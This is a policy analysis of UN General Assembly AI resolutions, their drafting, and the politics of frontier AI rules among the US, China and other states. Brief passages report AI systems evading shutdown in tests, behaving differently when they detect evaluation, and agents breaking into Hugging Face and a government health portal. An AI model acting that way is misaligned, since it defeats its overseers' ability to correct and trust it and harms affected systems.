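The UN General Assembly's three main resolutions on civilian AI contain weaker language on frontier risks than the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union issued at Bletchley Park in November 2023. None of the three mentions catastrophic harm or loss of control of AI systems. But it is hard to show that reluctant governments caused these omissions. Assembly members can outvote objectors, as OPCW and IAEA members have done, so the sponsors sought consensus by choice. The two 2024 resolutions were mainly about economic development, and the published drafts of the 2025 resolution never contained such language. In July 2026, the first report of a scientific panel that the Assembly had created did discuss frontier risks, but it imposes no duties on governments or companies.

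### The baseline from Bletchley and Seoul

The British government called the Bletchley summit to discuss frontier AI. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the participants warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned "issues of control", meaning that a system might not do what people intend. They agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring those systems were safe, including through testing.

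China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia took part, so the baseline was not a purely Western text. China accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, so anyone who suspects it of keeping the word out of later UN resolutions has to explain the change. However, the declaration was only a political statement. It did not define an unacceptable risk, and it let countries take different approaches according to their circumstances and laws.

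The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen companies that signed up, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. They promised to describe when a severe risk would become intolerable. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below agreed thresholds. Separately, 27 nations said they would develop shared thresholds, including for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*).

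The General Assembly adopted its first AI resolution two months before the Seoul summit, so the resolution's sponsors could not have removed commitments that companies had not yet made. The Seoul texts are a fair comparison only for later resolutions.

### Three resolutions without a vote

The United States led the negotiations on resolution 78/265, which the General Assembly adopted in March 2024 (UN General Assembly, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024)). China led the negotiations on resolution 78/311, adopted that July (UN General Assembly, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024)). In August 2025, resolution 79/325 set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*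 (2025)). The Assembly adopted all three without a vote.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | 78/265, March 2024 | 78/311, July 2024 | 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | "Serious, even catastrophic" | Accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors" | "Potential risks and challenges" | "Risks", without examples |
| Loss of control | "Issues of control" | No mention; promotes human oversight of automated decisions | No mention | No mention; human oversight is a topic for the dialogue |
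| Weapons misuse | Concern about biotechnology and cybersecurity | Only general references to misuse | Only a general reference to malicious use | No mention |
| Risk thresholds | None | None | None | None |
| Testing before release | Frontier developers have a strong responsibility for safety testing | Encourages testing before deployment | No request for it | No mention |
| Military use | Not discussed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
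| Development aid | Supports help for developing countries | A central aim | The main purpose | A topic for the dialogue |

The American-led resolution goes further than Bletchley on some points. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. It also encourages testing before deployment for civilian AI in general, while the Bletchley participants were mostly thinking of the most powerful systems. A government worried about biased welfare software would probably prefer the Assembly's text, but one worried about a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen would prefer Bletchley's.

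The resolution mentions accidents and malicious actors at the end of a long list of dangers to development, equality and human rights. The American representative spoke of AI's "existential challenges" when she introduced the text, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. But her example was AI-generated content that might undermine elections, not a system that escapes control.

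China's resolution is about helping developing countries acquire computing infrastructure, skills and technology. It reaffirms the American one, so it did not replace the earlier language on testing with something weaker.

The resolutions' exclusion of military AI does not explain why the Assembly left out the misuse risks that had worried governments at Bletchley. The exclusion covers armies' use of AI, but a private individual who uses a chatbot to design a weapon is not using AI for military purposes in the ordinary sense.

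In September 2024, between the second and third resolutions, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital technology. They recognised a need to "identify and mitigate risks" and to ensure human oversight of emerging technologies in ways that advance sustainable development and human rights. This language was again more general than the Bletchley Declaration's. The compact contributed to work on frontier risks mainly by committing governments to create the scientific panel and the dialogue. The Assembly settled the details of both in resolution 79/325.

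### What changed in the 2025 drafts

The negotiations over resolution 79/325 produced the best record of what governments added and removed. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists the stages, from a first consultation in January 2025 to a fourth revision of the draft in July. Delegations went through the first full draft five times.

In February the negotiators circulated the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a summary of the early consultations. It proposed that the panel scan the horizon for new developments and give early warnings. A full draft followed in March, which the International Chamber of Commerce reproduced paragraph by paragraph in its comments on the negotiations (ICC 2025). The two June revisions, both titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (United Nations, 2025), show how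 far the text had changed.

| Subject | Earlier version | Adopted text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the panel assesses | Opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts (March) | Opportunities, risks and impacts | Narrower |
| Future dangers | Horizon scanning and "early warnings" (February) | No mention | Weaker |
| Reports | "Timely and responsive outputs", including an annual report (March) | One "non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with thematic briefs | Narrower |
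| Candidates' conflicts of interest | Disclosure compulsory (March), then only encouraged (4 June) | Disclosure compulsory | Restored |
| Military AI | A reference to the compact's non-military scope (4 June) | The panel's and the dialogue's activities cover only non-military AI | More explicit limit |
| Next step for governments | A resolution on AI governance before a review of the compact (24 June) | Consultations on "common understandings" before that review | Weaker |

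The panel lost the explicit task of assessing capabilities some time between March and early June. This matters for frontier risks because governments at Bletchley had traced the danger to what the most capable models could do. The change also comes closest to dilution under the test used for the other cases, because the final mandate is narrower than the March draft, which was an actual proposal.

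The February paper is a weaker point of comparison because it warned that it was not necessarily proposing language for the resolution. The plan for a later resolution on AI governance may also have been a brief experiment. It appeared in the United Nations draft of 24 June, whereas the 4 June draft had planned only a chapter on AI governance within the review. The adopted text falls between the two drafts.

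The drafts do not show which governments asked for each change, but some pressure came from outside government. In its comments, the ICC, a business group, wanted the panel to summarise existing knowledge instead of doing new research, and the June draft limited it to "existing research". But the ICC kept "capabilities" in its own suggested wording, so its objections do not explain why that word disappeared.

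None of the drafts from February, March or June mentioned catastrophic harm, loss of control or thresholds for dangerous models. The negotiators narrowed the panel's mandate, but they did not have to delete the Bletchley or Seoul language to reach agreement, because the drafts did not include it.

### Bargained away, never proposed or out of place?

The resolutions could lack language on frontier risks because sponsors traded it away, nobody proposed it, or the resolutions had another purpose. The last explanation fits the Chinese resolution best. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American measure "more general" and said his own focused on capacity-building, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. A resolution on technical assistance would not normally include rules for testing dangerous models. Many of its supporters also wanted more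 access to AI rather than tighter limits on it.

The American resolution is harder to judge because the tabled text cannot show what the United States had already conceded. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 19 were among the 55 sponsors when the United States tabled the text on 11 March 2024. These governments had warned of catastrophic harm four months earlier, and they might have given up that warning to win wider support. The American representative told the Assembly that her country had worked with more than 120 others on a text that would cement a global consensus, and most of that work must have come before the text was tabled.

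But they might also have thought that the warning belonged elsewhere. The resolution's title ends with "for sustainable development", and it came under an agenda item on economic and social conferences. The governments most concerned about frontier risks already had their own series of summits. In May 2024, leaders in Seoul welcomed the Assembly's resolution for having "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards" (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), so they evidently did not see it as a failed attempt at their own agenda.

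This makes a difference in purpose a somewhat more likely explanation than a concession, though the two overlap. A sponsor that expects an objection can leave a clause out before anybody sees it, or choose a subject on which few will object. The desire for consensus would then have weakened the resolution without leaving a deletion in any draft. The summits could also have made this concession easier, because the United States could leave frontier risks out of an Assembly resolution and pursue them in Seoul, much as it had handled interdiction during the talks on Resolution 1540. An American draft from before the talks with other governments would be the best evidence of whether this happened.

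The evidence suggests that the 2025 resolution lacks language on frontier risks because nobody formally proposed it. The omission may not have seemed important, since a mandate for scientists does not need to list every danger they should study. Some governments may have raised these risks in the closed talks, but if so, they did not persuade the negotiators to include them in the drafts.

### Could the sponsors have called a vote?

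China's resolution had more than 140 sponsors, according to China Daily (2024), a Chinese state newspaper. Two-thirds of all 193 members is 129 votes, so China could have passed any text that its sponsors supported. The United States had fewer sponsors when it introduced its resolution, but it could have added a paragraph on catastrophic risks and asked for a vote. If that paragraph was missing because a few governments disliked it, the American delegation chose to satisfy them.

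There are good reasons to make that choice. An Assembly resolution is only a recommendation, so much of its value depends on how many governments support it and how important they are. For frontier AI, some governments also matter much more than others. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to estimates in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The other 191 members could pass a strict resolution against both countries' wishes, but the two countries that opposed it would have most of the computing power it was meant to cover.

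A General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons gave the majority a forum outside the Geneva talks, where states decide by consensus. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution that set up informal consultations in New York. The vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. SIPRI reports that discussions expanded to New York in 2025, and that the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026. But many of the conversations remained exploratory.

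Voting therefore allowed the majority to discuss, over Russia's objection, a subject that the civilian resolutions exclude, but it did not produce a ban or limit on these weapons. The comparison is imperfect because governments may guard their military options more closely than civilian ones. Still, it gives little reason to think that a vote in March 2024 would have produced strict rules for frontier models.

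The Assembly also voted when it appointed the scientific panel's 40 members in February 2026, approving them 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States had led the Assembly's first AI resolution two years earlier, under a different president. Its objection could not stop the appointments, and the panel began work with two American members.

### Frontier risks return

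The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (United Nations 2026), shortly before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva (UN News 2026). The report returns to most of the subjects that the resolutions left out.

The panel warns that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Novices might use advanced systems to carry out cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology. The panel found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, which makes good results harder to trust.

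The report also describes how leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds. The companies set those thresholds themselves, without standard evaluations or outside checks, and design most of the safety tests they have to pass. The panel compares this unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess.

The panel's narrower mandate has done little harm so far. The panel evidently studied AI capabilities even though the word "capabilities" was removed from its mandate, and one of its main findings is that they are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The United Nations also describes the panel on its website as an "early-warning system", although the Assembly had dropped that task from the resolution.

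This is partly because governments do not approve the panel's findings. The Assembly appoints the members, who serve in a personal capacity, and can question the co-chairs up to twice a year, but the panel had full discretion over what went into the report. The report needed broad agreement among 40 experts, none of whom had to endorse every point. A government could not remove a sentence about loss of control by objecting to it, much as a country cannot change its own FATF rating.

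The choice of experts probably mattered as well. Yoshua Bengio, one of the UN panel's two co-chairs, also leads the series of scientific reports that governments commissioned at Bletchley. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest of these, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the UN nominated a representative to that report's advisory panel. The smaller group's concerns could therefore reach the universal body through him, without negotiation between governments. The UN panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a Filipino journalist, and the UN panel's report gives much of its space to development, human rights and unequal access.

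The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe a danger without telling governments what to do about it. Its members do not speak for the UN. The companies in Seoul promised not to release a model above a certain level of risk. The panel points out that nobody outside those companies verifies the level, but it does not set one of its own. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

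The dialogue also has limited powers. It meets for at most two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary that governments do not have to negotiate. This avoids arguments over wording, an advantage the ICC pointed out during the drafting, but the summary does not commit anyone to a rule on frontier models.

Governments are due to try to agree on a text around the second dialogue, in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs will hold consultations on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. A government that dislikes the panel's warnings will have more influence over this text than it had over the panel's report, especially if the co-chairs insist on consensus. During the same review, the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the dialogue should continue. Resolution 79/325 does not specify what happens to them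 if the Assembly makes no decision.

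## Who would pay for frontier AI rules, and who would want to block them?

Strict rules on frontier AI would probably burden the United States and China most, because most of the leading developers and computing power are in those two countries. They therefore have the strongest reasons to object to most rules, and neither is a late joiner. The main exceptions are limits on open models and on access to chips and advanced systems, which would hurt many countries that have no frontier developer. American conduct in 2025 and 2026 fits this pattern fairly well. The evidence on other governments is thinner, because they have mostly been discussing non-binding declarations.

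### Where the costs would fall

The United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the supercomputing power that the UN panel counted, and American companies are spending heavily to stay ahead. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) put the four largest companies' planned spending on AI infrastructure that year at nearly 700 billion dollars. Kratsios heads the White House's science and technology office and was promoting American exports, but the figure gives an idea of how much money is at stake. A rule that delayed new models would also delay the income these companies hope to earn from them.

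A test that costs the same for every model takes a larger share of a smaller developer's budget. France would therefore have a reason to ask for a threshold high enough to exempt smaller developers such as its own Mistral, and might then welcome strict rules for Mistral's larger American rivals.

Countries that host large data centres for foreign companies would have to know what those companies were training, and would lose business if developers trained fewer models. For now, American policy may threaten these countries more than any international rule. In November 2026 President Donald Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

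Frontier developers also depend on a few suppliers, including the American chip designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. These companies would lose orders in a slowdown, but their governments could help enforce it, since developers cannot train much larger models without more chips. Taiwan has no seat at the UN, so the government of one of the most important suppliers would have no vote on a rule adopted there.

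Many other countries rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A ministry or company with a copy can adapt the model to a local language without sending its data abroad. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish some of the best-known open-weight models.

Most countries mainly buy access to systems that run elsewhere. Kratsios said a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them are outside the United States. Safety rules might bring these users higher prices or later releases, but they would also benefit if the rules prevented a disaster.

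### Five possible rules

The entries in this table are inferences from where the developers, computing power and users are. They are not positions that governments have announced.

| Rule | Who pays | Who gains | Who is pivotal | What a holdout could demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers, through delay and disclosure; users, who wait longer | Everyone a dangerous model could harm | The United States and China | Its own testers, and secrecy about the results |
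| Reporting of large training runs | Developers and data-centre owners, who lose some secrecy | Governments that would otherwise learn of new models late | The United States, China and countries with large data centres for rent | A high threshold, or limits on who sees the reports |
| Protection of model weights | Developers and data-centre hosts, through spending on security | Developers with something to steal, and everyone at risk from stolen models | Every country that holds a copy of a frontier model's weights | Help with security, or access to the models |
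| Limits on open release | Publishers of open models, and their users in many countries | Sellers of closed models, and people at risk from misuse | Every country with a developer able to publish a dangerous model | Cheap access to closed models, or exemptions for less capable open ones |
| Agreed slowdown | Leading developers, their investors and chip suppliers; users, who wait for benefits | Everyone at risk, and countries trying to catch up | The United States, China and the main chip suppliers | Inspection of its rivals, or more chips |

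Leading developers have a reason to want any rule on testing before release to cover their rivals, even if they would prefer no rule. If a test took three months, a company that had to wait while its competitors released their models could lose customers. If they all had to wait three months, none would gain an advantage over the others. A government might still object to such a rule because foreign testers could learn what its best models can do.

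Reporting a training run requires little more than paperwork, but the reports could reveal how fast a developer is moving. A small latecomer could also cause the most trouble under this rule. If a country with large data centres refused to report, developers could train their models there. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 16 November 2026 to cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. American officials evidently think it matters where data centres are. A host country that understood this could ask for investment or chips in return for its cooperation.

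Protecting weights is the easiest of the five to reconcile with developers' own interests, because a company that pays for better security is less likely to lose a model that cost a great deal to train. A government that hoped to steal foreign models would lose from the rule, but it could hardly give that as its reason for objecting. It is harder to settle where developers may store copies. A data centre needs a copy of the weights to run a model, so a strict standard could keep the best systems out of countries that can't guard them well. Those countries might have to send their data abroad or accept a less capable system.

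### A leader's reason to refuse a slowdown

A slowdown would burden the leading states more than any of the other rules, and the burden would depend on their rivalry as well as on lost income. Suppose that if the United States and China slow down together, each loses 3 units and gains 5 from the lower risk, for a net gain of 2. Now suppose the slowdown also lets China narrow the American lead, and the United States values the lost ground at 4 units. Its balance is then 5 − 3 − 4, or −2, so it refuses. A country with no frontier developer might gain almost the full 5 units.

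These figures are invented, but American officials do value the lead highly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November 2026, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

The American and Chinese governments would probably also want different kinds of slowdown. A fixed ceiling on capability would let China catch up while American companies waited at the limit. An equal reduction in the speed of progress would preserve the American lead, so China might see it as an agreement to stay in second place. Each government would have a reason to veto the version the other preferred, much as African and Western governments did with the definition of conflict diamonds.

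### Where late joiners would lose

Limits on open release are the clearest exception to the idea that leading states have the most reason to block rules. Testing developers in California or Beijing costs a country without a frontier developer little, but limits on open release may deprive it of a tool that its own companies use every day. In New Delhi, Kratsios promoted American open-source models partly because other countries can train them further for their own languages and cultures. An international ban on publishing such models would remove part of what he was offering.

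The size of the loss depends on where the limit is and how far open models are behind the best closed ones. If open models trail by a year, a limit at today's frontier would not affect new open releases for about a year, and users could keep the models they had already downloaded. A lower limit would stop new releases at once. Developing countries could therefore accept a high limit and oppose a low one without rejecting safety rules in general.

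China would be pivotal for a different reason, because if it kept allowing its companies to publish powerful models, people everywhere could download them, whatever other governments had agreed. Bessent claims that any AI-based attack comes from foreign models, which he describes as predominantly Chinese and dangerous. That claim gives the United States a motive to restrict Chinese open models, but it does not accurately describe the known incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A rule aimed only at open models would not have prevented either incident.

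Limits on access would also hurt many late joiners. Kratsios complained that the previous American administration's system for controlling AI exports put partners such as India in a "supposed second tier". Trump repealed that system. An international agreement that let only approved countries buy advanced chips could create a similar ranking, and governments in the lower group would have good reason to block the agreement. They would have a much weaker objection if it regulated how developers build their models and did not restrict access.

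### From Paris to New Delhi

Recent summits are an imperfect test because their texts were voluntary. A clear counterexample would be if countries without frontier developers blocked a testing rule that the United States and China both accepted. This did not happen at any summit in 2025 or 2026.

In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement at the Paris AI summit. The American refusal fits the hypothesis, although a non-binding statement would have cost American companies little. Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" there, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The British refusal fits less well, because the government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough about national security. If that was its real reason, it objected partly because the statement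 did too little.

A year later the United States signed the declaration from the New Delhi summit, the first of the series held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). China, the European Union and every G7 country also endorsed it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers when the declaration was adopted. Brookings put the total above 90 by March.

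They could all sign because the declaration contained no concrete commitments. A revised draft on file at the Council of the European Union already described the summit's guidelines and principles as "voluntary and non-binding". There is no sign that a reluctant government had to remove a binding duty at the last minute, though one may have objected earlier.

Even so, the move away from safety between Bletchley and New Delhi seems to support the argument about late joiners. About three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi text as the Bletchley one, but the New Delhi text was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, not about catastrophic harm. Brookings attributes the change to many countries' desire to take part in AI and their fear that high costs, regulation or unsuitable systems will exclude them.

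But the United States, the leading AI state, wanted the same change. Kratsios recalled that Vance had tried in Paris to turn the discussion from safety to opportunity. He called the new direction clearly positive but complained that the change was still mostly cosmetic. India and other developing countries may have altered the agenda, but they did not have to overcome American demands for stricter rules, so it is hard to blame the result on wider membership alone.

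### Who rejects binding rules?

The United States has been the most explicit opponent. In New Delhi, Kratsios repeated that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI". In November 2026, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Frudd reports that after the summit Trump told Fox News he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". This comes close to saying that the United States will block any rules that cost it too much.

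Cost doesn't explain everything. Kratsios also objected to central control in principle, warning that safety could become an excuse for tyranny, and argued that AI policy should be local. The United States was already a leading AI power when it led the General Assembly's first AI resolution, so the change of president explains much of its change in attitude. But the resolution doesn't show that the earlier administration would have accepted binding limits.

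China's position is harder to judge. In the summer of 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should remain "always under human control" and called for more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. This sounds more favourable to regulation than anything Trump has said. But China risks little by calling for rules while the United States is refusing them, and Xi's general appeal did not commit Chinese companies to foreign inspection or limits on open models. A better test would be whether China accepted such a duty after the United States had agreed to it.

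Middle powers have more to gain from international rules because they have less influence over the leading developers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in November that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks. His remarks fit the hypothesis, but he did not have to say which costs Canada would accept.

The Group of 77, a UN coalition of more than 130 developing countries, is the largest group of potential late joiners. Many of its members supported China's resolution on technical help and the New Delhi declaration, so they evidently care about access and investment. They would not necessarily oppose tests on American or Chinese models. They would probably resist rules that made models scarcer or more expensive, but might accept strict obligations for foreign developers if their own access improved. This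 is an inference, because they did not have to choose between safety and access to support either text.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

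The accord suggests that companies would not reject a binding rule over the direct cost of testing. The companies that would pay for outside evaluation agreed to it, and the text acknowledges that governments may eventually want to make the measures law. But the companies may also have expected the evaluations to be undemanding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The accord creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

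All six signatories are American, so the accord doesn't assure them that Chinese developers will face similar delays. It covers part of what a testing rule would require, but very little of what a slowdown would require. It also leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves. A government that opposes international control can accept this arrangement much more easily than it can accept foreign inspectors.

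### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have been willing to cooperate on AI where it requires little of them. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they announced further talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement, which are almost identical except that the American version says "super intelligence" and the Chinese version says "AI". Neither version mentions a limit on models.

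Even an incident channel needs some domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. This would require much less than reporting every large training run, but officials could later extend the system.

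In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but did not report what the guardrails would be or when they would apply.

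Bessent added that both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military action. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. The promise covers the use of AI in war and leaves both countries free to build more capable models. Bessent said it had nothing to do with their competition.

The American chip restrictions of 16 November came three days before the meeting. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the current relationship allows. He sees the United States as ahead, but China as close enough to believe it can catch up. This supports the view that rivalry between the two countries is a bigger obstacle to a slowdown than the number of countries that must approve it.

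### What could change their minds?

A serious incident could make the leading states value safety more. In the invented example, the United States refused a slowdown because its balance was −2. If an accident raised the value of lower risk from 5 units to 8, the balance would become +1 and the United States would accept. A similar shift may have begun in 2026. The White House accord, which asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways, followed several disclosures of such behaviour. Trump promised joint guardrails after further incidents and a run of technical outages at home. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one.

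An incident can also make a leader more determined to stay ahead. Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is to keep American laboratories at the frontier. If an attack raised the value of lower risk to 8 units but also raised the value of the lead from 4 to 7, the balance would still be −2. The American response would depend largely on whether people blamed the attack on a rival or on a loss of control that could happen to any developer.

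Two governments that each feared the other's lead in AI might agree to limits if neither knew who would win the race. A country that expected to fall behind might prefer a joint limit to an open race. But the country that expected to lead would have less reason to agree, unless it also worried about losing control of its own systems. An agreement seems most likely when both governments are unsure who would win and afraid of the technology.

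Governments could also accept AI rules in return for trade concessions. Underdal's law assumes that governments judge a rule on its own merits, but the American and Chinese talks on AI began within trade negotiations. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the September summit also produced a 30-billion-dollar arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts. China could ask for lower tariffs or better chips in return for accepting a limit on its models. The United States might refuse to relax chip controls, since more chips would help China close the gap, but it could find tariffs easier to concede.

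Countries that mainly buy access could also use their markets as leverage. If they jointly refused to admit untested models, American companies would have to accept testing or risk losing many of their foreign users. However, losing those users would not necessarily mean losing a proportionate share of revenue, and a government that badly wanted the newest system might admit it untested. The United States could also retaliate against countries that closed their markets.

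Aid matters most for limits on open models, where the late joiners have the best reason to object. Leading states could offer them cheap access to tested models, or computing power for local use. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced American finance for AI projects in developing countries and technical volunteers to help with them. He presented these programmes as a way to spread American technology and did not make them conditional on safety rules. He also promised that American companies would build infrastructure for other countries, but Trump later threatened to stop them from building data centres abroad. A government asked to give up open models would want more reliable access than these promises provide.

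## Would frontier AI rules be diluted if they became universal?

A testing rule for frontier AI would probably become much weaker at a conference where every government had a veto. But the most important objections would come from the United States or China, and a small club would need both countries too. A rule that is hard to update is a greater danger for AI than for diamonds or banking, because a technical threshold can go out of date within two years. If the United States or China refuses a strict rule, a weaker one that it accepts may reduce risk more.

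### One rule, five routes

Suppose a club of willing governments has adopted a rule for its own developers. Before releasing a model above a certain size, a developer must test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and whether people could lose control of it. The developer may not release the model if the risk exceeds a stated level. The rule has two thresholds, a trigger for testing (the model's size) and a release limit (the stated level of risk).

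| Route to universal adoption | Who can block the rule | If there is no agreement | Likelier failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty conference that needs consensus | Any government taking part | No common rule | Dilution |
| Security Council resolution | Any permanent member, or seven members that withhold their votes | No common rule | Dilution, then non-enforcement against permanent members |
| General Assembly resolution | No single government | No recommendation | Non-enforcement |
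| Small body that evaluates all states | Any member, but no outsider | The body's existing rule stays | Freezing |
| Treaty body with majority voting | A large enough minority of members | The existing rule stays | Non-enforcement |

If the talks fail on any of these routes, the club's own rule still applies to its members. The founders end up with a weaker rule only if they let a universal text replace their own.

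States at a treaty conference would probably press for vaguer duties. Trump, who opposes global regulation of AI, said on 19 November 2026 that he and Xi both saw value in at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Xi has promoted open-source AI to developing countries, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports, so China might ask to exempt open-weight models.

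Delegates would also struggle to agree on which models the rules should cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions define which general-purpose models they regulate. Fifteen of those use a written description or the kind of content a model produces, and only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold. The governments address similar subjects but differ on almost everything else. A conference could therefore agree quite easily that developers should test "advanced" models, but leave each government to decide which models qualify.

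In the Security Council, the United States and China could weaken the rule before the ten elected members saw it, as China did with interdiction in Resolution 1540. The resolution would then bind all 193 UN members, most of which have no frontier developer. If an American or Chinese company released a model above the limit, its government could veto any action in response. Either government could also veto a stricter limit later.

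The sponsors of a General Assembly resolution could keep the release limit and accept some votes against it, but companies could ignore the limit because it would only be a recommendation. If the sponsors insisted on consensus, they would probably get a vaguer text that companies could ignore just as easily.

A small body like the FATF would write the rule, evaluate every country with a frontier developer or large data centres, and publish the results. If the United States and China both belonged, either could block a change, so the first version might last a long time. If one of them stayed out, the body could criticise that country, but doing more would require members willing to lose business with it, and the FATF's plenary could not agree to list Russia.

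The hardest part of founding a treaty body with majority voting would be getting governments to join, because each one can refuse. Once they had joined, a majority could rule that a country had let one of its developers break the rules, much as OPCW members ruled against Syria. But the majority could not make that country admit testers or stay in the treaty.

### How quickly a threshold ages

An AI rule that sets a numerical threshold may apply to the wrong models before enough governments have ratified it. By contrast, a definition of conflict diamonds can stay useful for years, through different wars, because diamonds do not change. The FATF has had to write rules for cryptocurrencies, but banks still have to identify their customers, as they did in 1990.

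EU law, for example, presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated how many models would exceed this threshold and one ten times higher.

| Training compute | Publicly available models, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
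|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecasts extend existing trends and could be far off. If they are right, the number of models above the EU's threshold will grow more than fivefold in under four years without any change in the law.

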